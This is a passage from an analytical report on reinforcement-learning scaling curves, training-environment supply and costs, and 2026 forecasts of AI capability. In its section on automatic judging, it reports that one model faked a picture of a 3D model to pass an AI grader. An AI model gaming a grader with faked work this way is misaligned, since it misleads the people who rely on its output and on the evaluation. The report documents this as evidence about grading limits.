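The test by Cheng and colleagues gives some support to that idea. On AIME 2024, their fitted slopes are 13 points per tenfold increase in compute for mathematics alone and 22 points with the coding problems added. That difference is much larger than the one between o1 and o3, although the training mixture changed fairly little. Its size is uncertain because the competition has only 30 problems and each slope comes from one run, but the difference is still a good reason not to treat 10,000 as a constant.

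The exchange rate also applies only to problems that a model can solve by thinking for longer. Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning can make a model capable of tasks that it couldn't do before with any amount of inference compute.

### Why neither law can describe a decline

The straight line has the same slope everywhere, so if it rises at all, it always rises. The S-shaped curve has a changing slope, but one that never changes sign. If q is the share of the total gain that the model has made, the slope against the natural logarithm of compute is

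(A − R₀) × B × q × (1 − q)

B is positive and q is between 0 and 1, so the sign of the slope depends only on whether the ceiling is above the starting score. That doesn't change during the run, so the curve can rise or fall throughout, but it can't rise and then fall.

In Zhu and colleagues' expanded-budget experiment, success in unfamiliar environments fell by 12.8 points as the training pool grew from 60 to 160 environments. Any curve that never falls must be off by at least 6.4 points at one or both of those pool sizes. A close fit to the rising part of a curve does not show whether performance will later decline. If the researchers had stopped at 60 environments, both laws might have fitted their results well and predicted either a plateau or further gains for larger pools.

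Theories that explain the scaling laws don't explain why performance declines, because they assume that it improves. Cheng and colleagues derive both laws as approximations over a limited range of training, for a single training task and for test tasks that benefit from it, which excludes the harmful transfer that their theorem allows. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) proposes a simplified model of GRPO training to explain why performance levels off, but not why it declines.

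Researchers could add a term for harm that grows with training or with the number of environments, but they could estimate it only from runs that had passed the peak or from separate measurements of interference and grader errors.

### From one pool to a larger one

The S-shaped law applies to a fixed model and fixed training data. When a developer adds environments, the curve's ceiling, midpoint and steepness can all change, and the old curve can't be used to predict how.

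To see why this matters, take the model in the worked example and suppose that its pool has 20 environments. The developer expands it to 160. If each environment needs as much practice as before and practice in one doesn't help in the others, the midpoint moves from 10,000 to 80,000 units. The ceiling on unfamiliar environments might rise to 0.70 because of the added variety, or fall to 0.50 because of interference or faulty graders. With the same starting score and steepness, the results would be:

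| Compute | 20 environments, ceiling 0.60 | 160 environments, ceiling 0.70 | 160 environments, ceiling 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.400 | 0.256 | 0.233 |
| 100,000 | 0.564 | 0.478 | 0.367 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.596 | 0.663 | 0.478 |

At 10,000 units, both larger pools perform much worse than the small one, and they differ from each other by only about 2 points, so it would be hard to tell the useful expansion from the harmful one in a short experiment. Only the useful expansion ever overtakes the small pool, at 270,000 units. A comparison at one fixed budget can therefore give the wrong ranking for a longer run, even when every measurement is accurate.

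Khatri and colleagues fitted their main curves to performance on new problems from the same collection as the training problems. If that collection grew, a test drawn this way would change with each expansion, so the ceilings fitted before and after an expansion couldn't be compared.

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to train on environment pools of several sizes, using several amounts of compute for each. He et al. varied the number of environments but kept the length of training fixed. Khatri et al. varied the length of training but used at most two domains. Zhu et al. trained on their full pool with two amounts of compute, enough to show that the model was still improving but not to estimate its performance ceiling.

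## What the curves imply for forecasts of AI capability

Suppose a developer has trained a model on one pool of environments and now has ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning. The next model's improvement will depend on how close the first one came to its ceiling, and on whether and how the developer changes the pool before training again.

### Another tenfold increase in compute

In the scaling-law example, a model starts at 0.20, has a ceiling of 0.60 and makes half its total gain in the first 10,000 units of compute. At 100,000 units it scores 0.564. Continuing to 1,000,000 units could have three outcomes. The last column assumes that a changed pool takes eight times as much compute to learn, as in the earlier expansion from 20 to 160 environments.

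| Pool | Ceiling | Score at 1,000,000 units | Change in points | Change if learning is slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.60 | 0.596 | +3 | n/a |
| Better environments | 0.70 | 0.695 | +13 | +10 |
| Worse environments | 0.50 | 0.497 | −7 | −9 |

Compute alone adds only 3 points, because the model has already made 91% of the gain that its pool of environments allows. Better environments add the other 10 points. Earlier in training, between 10,000 and 100,000 units of compute, the model gains 16 points with no change in the pool. Environments therefore matter most to a forecast when a developer is near the ceiling of its current pool, but outsiders can seldom tell when a developer has reached that stage.

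Successive improvements to the environment pool can also produce a trend that looks like a scaling law for compute. In the same example, if the developer uses better pools to raise the ceiling to 0.73 for the run of 1,000,000 units and to 0.89 for a run of 10,000,000, the scores stay within half a point of the straight line. Extrapolating that line assumes that the developer will keep finding better environments at the same pace.

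### Why a worse pool seldom produces a worse product

The 7-point loss occurred in a training run, and customers may never see the resulting model, because the developer still has the version that scored 0.564 and can release that instead. The developer may also discover the bad pool through short trial runs before starting the expensive one, in which case it can train on the old pool and gain 3 points.

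These options raise the average outcome. If the three cases were equally likely and the developer had to accept the result, the expected gain would be about 3 points. Keeping the earlier model when the new one is worse raises that to about 5.4, and spotting the bad pool in advance raises it to 6.5. A bad expansion usually just wastes compute and time, so a published peak and decline is a poor guide to what companies will release.

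The safeguards can fail, though. A short trial could easily pick the wrong pool if the new environments take longer to learn. Developers will also miss losses that their tests don't cover. The five-domain model in *To Mix or To Merge*, for instance, matched its specialists on the benchmarks while becoming much worse at judging its own reasoning.

### Whether good environments would bring a jump

Barber and Denain call creating environments and tasks a key bottleneck, since additional compute may be wasted without diverse, high-quality tasks. Some people draw a more optimistic conclusion from this. They argue that performance has hit a low ceiling because developers couldn't get enough good environments quickly and scaled up compute on poor ones instead, and that a large supply of good environments would make performance jump.

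Some of the experiments support the idea. Zeng and colleagues took a small model that had stopped improving on its old problems and got it to improve again by adding new environments. Shum and colleagues raised a plateau by improving only the rewards. But these were small models. Whether leading developers could make similar gains depends on how bad their current pools of training environments are, and they don't publish that information.

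People had previously expected a jump in capability from more compute. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* pointed out that DeepSeek had spent only about $1 million on reinforcement learning for its R1 model, while leading laboratories often spent tens of millions on the earlier text-prediction phase, so much larger reinforcement-learning budgets seemed likely to bring much better results soon.

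In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) measured progress by the time horizon, the length of software task, in hours of a human professional's work, that a model completes in half its attempts. Greenblatt had thought that large increases in reinforcement learning might bring the horizon to eight hours by August 2025. Instead, progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, with no very large jump. The horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer record.

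One reply was that the environments had been too poor for a fair test. In September 2025, Greenblatt responded in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that better environments are already part of the trend. Companies had been improving them throughout late 2024 and 2025, and Greenblatt thinks this produced a substantial part of the progress in those years. On this view, further improvement keeps the trend going, and progress would have slowed without it.

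The argument assumes that a steady trend in technology is the sum of many hard-won advances, several of which seem, to the people working on them, big enough to break the trend. Greenblatt counts perhaps two in about 20 years that did: deep learning at scale, and possibly the training of large models to predict text. That is roughly one a decade, so any particular candidate has a low prior probability of breaking the trend.

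Greenblatt also takes up several objections:

- Companies may only recently have begun to take environments seriously. Greenblatt replies that the people and money they move to environments come from other work that was nearly as useful, so the overall pace changes little.
- Companies may have been botching their largest runs and could speed up once they stop. Greenblatt expects them always to botch some, since they get only one or a few attempts at each new scale. Even a fourfold gain in effective compute would be worth only about half a year of progress.
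- OpenAI's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad may have come from a breakthrough in checking answers. Greenblatt guesses that this would add less than a quarter of a year's progress in software engineering.

The half-year figure also suggests that a developer would lose months rather than years if an expansion failed and it had to fall back to a run a quarter of the size.

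Greenblatt's argument is a good reason to doubt a sudden jump, but a weaker reason to expect the trend to last, because Greenblatt grants that such trends have depended on exponentially growing effort. If spending on environments has to level off, the same reasoning implies a slowdown. Greenblatt allows for an exception if good environments turn out to be a much better use of money than anything else, but saw no public evidence that they are.

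### The end of fast growth in training compute

In *How far can reasoning models scale*, published by Epoch AI in May 2025, Josh You forecasts how long developers could keep multiplying the compute used for reasoning training. The forecast starts from OpenAI's o3, which used ten times as much reasoning training as o1 and came out four months later. At that rate, reasoning training would soon use as much compute as the largest training runs of any kind, and from then on could grow only as fast as training compute overall, about fourfold a year.

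The timing depends on the size of the gap. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, which performed about as well as o1, at 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, while the largest runs exceeded 10²⁶. Closing that gap, a factor of about 170, would take a little over two tenfold increases, or 7 to 11 months at one increase every three to five months. After that, each tenfold increase would take about 20 months. If scores followed the straight line in the worked example, the yearly gain would fall from 49 points to 10.

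The starting point for forecasts is uncertain, because the amount of compute used in training can't be inferred from good results. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning did well on benchmarks with less than 10²⁰ operations of reinforcement learning because it had first been trained on the recorded reasoning of an OpenAI model. Josh You also warned that developers might run short of suitable problems before chips. But progress might stay fast if most of it has come from better data and algorithms.

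Toby Ord's high estimate of the compute needed for further gains leads to a similar conclusion. Ord and Epoch AI agree more than they seem to, since both expect compute to get harder to multiply. They differ over how far improved environments and methods can make up for this.

Spending figures are consistent with slower growth in compute. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. Doubling the budget can't pay for a tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute every few months once reinforcement learning is a large part of that budget. But the projection covers all research, and each dollar buys more computing over time, so it can't be used to work out how fast reinforcement-learning compute grew.

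### What tasks cost

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task costs $200 to $2,000, and occasionally $20,000 for complex software engineering. Simulated applications cost more, from about $20,000 for a copy of a website to about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack, though one copy can support many tasks. Exclusive use costs four or five times as much.

Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on compute per task during training. A high estimate benefits anyone who sells expensive tasks, because it makes their price look small. If the figure is about right, a $200 task costs $2,600 in total and a $2,000 task costs $4,400. If every expensive task is sound and a faulty task wastes all its compute, the cheap tasks are the better buy only when at least 59% of them are sound. Two of the five public collections in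 Prime Intellect's audit fell below that threshold.

Greenblatt approached the same question by starting from company budgets. OpenAI was on course to spend perhaps $30 billion in 2025 and Anthropic about $6 billion. If companies with budgets that size spent a twentieth of them on environments, that could easily come to $1 billion. Barber and Denain cite a report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Greenblatt's estimate of compute is $10 to $1,000 per task, which is lower than Mechanize's and assumes 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each.

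Together, the two estimates show what $1 billion would buy and what it would cost to use. At the prices Greenblatt gives for "environments", most would be single tasks, often among many similar ones built from the same design.

| Price per task | Tasks for $1 billion | Compute, Greenblatt's range | Compute, Mechanize's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10 million | $0.1–10 billion | $24 billion |
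| $1,000 | 1 million | $10 million–1 billion | $2.4 billion |
| $10,000 | 100,000 | $1–100 million | $240 million |

If Mechanize's estimate of compute per task is right, training once on ten million cheap tasks would cost more than OpenAI is projected to spend on research compute in 2026. Compute would then limit the number of tasks, and a sensible buyer would choose fewer, better ones. If Greenblatt's low estimate is right, compute is cheap enough that the supply of tasks is the limit. The estimates differ by a factor of up to 240, so it is unclear from costs alone whether environments are the bottleneck.

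Developers may also have to keep buying environments. Each environment can be used in several training runs, but Greenblatt notes that environments could eventually become obsolete. If they do, a forecast should consider how many useful tasks a developer can add each year as well as how many it owns.

The training environments developers buy affect which abilities improve. Barber and Denain's interviewees expected most growth in coding and in office work such as filing expense reports or updating customer records, which are valuable and easy to measure. One thought demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking, and another said training on them transfers less well to other abilities. Tenfold growth in compute could therefore bring large gains in the areas companies are paying for and small ones elsewhere, even if the average curve stays smooth.

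### Environments built by AI

If models could build their own environments, the supply might grow as fast as compute. Greenblatt expected this to happen gradually. Models can help people build mediocre environments well before they can build good ones alone, so there is no obvious point at which progress should suddenly speed up. Human engineers take perhaps a few days to design a high-quality new class of environment, so a model might need to complete 24-hour tasks at least 80% of the time before it could do most of the work itself. Greenblatt put that about three years away.

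A reader objected that this treats automation too lightly, since models that build training environments for better models are a plausible route to self-improvement. Greenblatt granted in the essay that such a loop could accelerate progress, as AI that automates other research could, but did not expect the effect to show up much in overall progress.

Automated construction is already routine for some kinds of environment. *Agent-World* and *EnvScaler* generated all their environments automatically, and DeepSeek and the LongCat team have trained on thousands. Most of these are text environments built around software tools, where a program can check whether an action had the right effect.

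Automating task creation saves less money than the drop in task prices suggests. If automation cuts the price of a task from $1,000 to $10 but training on it still takes $2,400 of compute, the total cost per task falls by only 29%. Even that saving can disappear if a larger share of the generated tasks are faulty. Speed may matter more, because interviewees complained more about the difficulty of managing experts and checking their work than about the price of hiring them.

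Automatic checking is hardest for work that has no tests. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace human judges with an AI agent that opens each piece of work and inspects it as a client would. The researchers set the AI judge's passing threshold so that its results matched those of human judges for four earlier models. The AI judge passed 17.9% and 18.8% of the work from two newer models, while human judges accepted 6.3% and 8.3%.

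The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could track progress, but a passing score no longer meant the same thing. One of the newer models used an image generator to fake a picture of a 3D model, which a judge would catch only by opening the 3D file. If a developer used such a judge as a grader, it would reward these fakes more often as the model got better at making them. Automated construction will therefore probably expand the supply of tasks with firm tests first, and forecasts for design or management work shouldn't assume the same growth.

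### The forecasts against the results of 2026

The judge was for the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, 3D design and data analysis. The score is the share of projects on which human evaluators consider an agent's work at least as good as a professional's. When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety had recorded 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

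This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI progress as a whole was about to stall. But raw percentages exaggerate how much progress sped up, because a success rate changes fastest in the middle of its range. The score rose by 13 points up to July and by 25 points from then to November, while the odds of success rose about sevenfold in the first period and nearly fourfold in the second. The second rise was still very fast, since that period was less than half as long.

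The increase since 2025 doesn't measure how much environments contributed, because the Center for AI Safety changed the test conditions along with the models. In the July results, each agent could work for up to 24 hours with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticised its work until the critic was satisfied or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per word. The Center says the critic improves results in practice, so some of the increase came from the way agents worked on the projects.

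Scores also depend on how much a model reasons when it is used, and more reasoning does not always raise them. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports Fable 5.2's results on a coding benchmark at several effort settings. The score at the highest setting was worse than at the setting just below it, and a task cost $44.70 on average, compared with $6.72 at a lower setting. A curve through the scores of successive models therefore combines the effects of effort settings with those of training.

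Anthropic lists a Remote Labor Index score of about 21% for its cheaper Opus 5.5, half that of Fable 5.2, though the company could presumably have used the same environments for both. Barber and Denain's interviewees did not name 3D design or animation among the growing areas. Gains in those two fields could have come from undisclosed environments, skills that transferred from other work, or better base models.

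High benchmark scores also don't guarantee reliable work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The two models in the title roughly tied on Epoch AI's general index of benchmarks but were 17 points apart on these tasks. A forecaster could therefore predict the index correctly and still misjudge how well a model would do this kind of work.

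### A large revision in November 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts three times in 2026. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved their forecasts only slightly earlier.

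The change in November was much larger. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. This means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

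Lifland and colleagues' biggest single source was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Lifland and colleagues converted these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

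They then estimated the arrival of the superhuman researcher in several ways:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's judgement about what research to do | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growing benefit to software research from each point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
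| The group's full model, restricted to cases with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

The five methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if they were independent. None includes the supply of environments as a separate input. If better environments helped produce the recent trend, the extrapolations include that contribution and depend on it continuing, as Greenblatt's argument does.

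METR's evidence can't isolate the effect of environments either. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the METR team spent 11 weeks studying internal test results, compute and staffing data, surveys and about 15 interviews. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Environments are one of many other possible causes, and the 80% attributed to AI may include some of their effect, since the research that AI now helps with includes writing tasks and graders. METR also thinks that factors other than AI help probably mattered more in late 2025, when Anthropic was reportedly considering its billion-dollar purchase. The timing is suggestive but doesn't show that the purchase, if Anthropic made it, had any effect.

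The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. Lorica reports that estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which are the easiest to turn into training environments. METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check whether changes in training data played a part.

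If METR is right, its findings weaken each of the three views. Progress in 2026 was well above the steady trend that Greenblatt took as the default, though Greenblatt's narrower claim that better environments wouldn't cause such a rise could still be true. The slowdown that Josh You thought possible did not appear in capabilities at Anthropic, but You's compute forecast doesn't depend on it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, which counts somewhat against a severe shortage of environments at Anthropic.

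### Questions to ask of a published curve

A forecaster can learn a good deal from a training curve by checking how the researchers made it:

- What did they increase: environment types, tasks, training samples or compute?
- Did the total amount of training stay fixed or grow with the pool?
- Did every model take the same test, on environments that none of them had trained in?
- How far beyond the data does the forecast reach? A sweep from 50 to 85 environments can't support a prediction for 850.
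- How many runs and how many different random pools stand behind each point?
- Who or what confirmed the gains, apart from the graders used in training?
- Did the base model, the length limit, the agent's tools or the budget per task change along the way? If so, the forecast has to assume that similar changes will continue.
- Are developers likely to buy or build environments for the ability in question? A curve for software repair, where tests are plentiful, may say little about animation.
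- Could the developer have discarded a bad result? A line through released models leaves out the failed runs, so it can show how fast products improve while hiding how much compute each improvement took.
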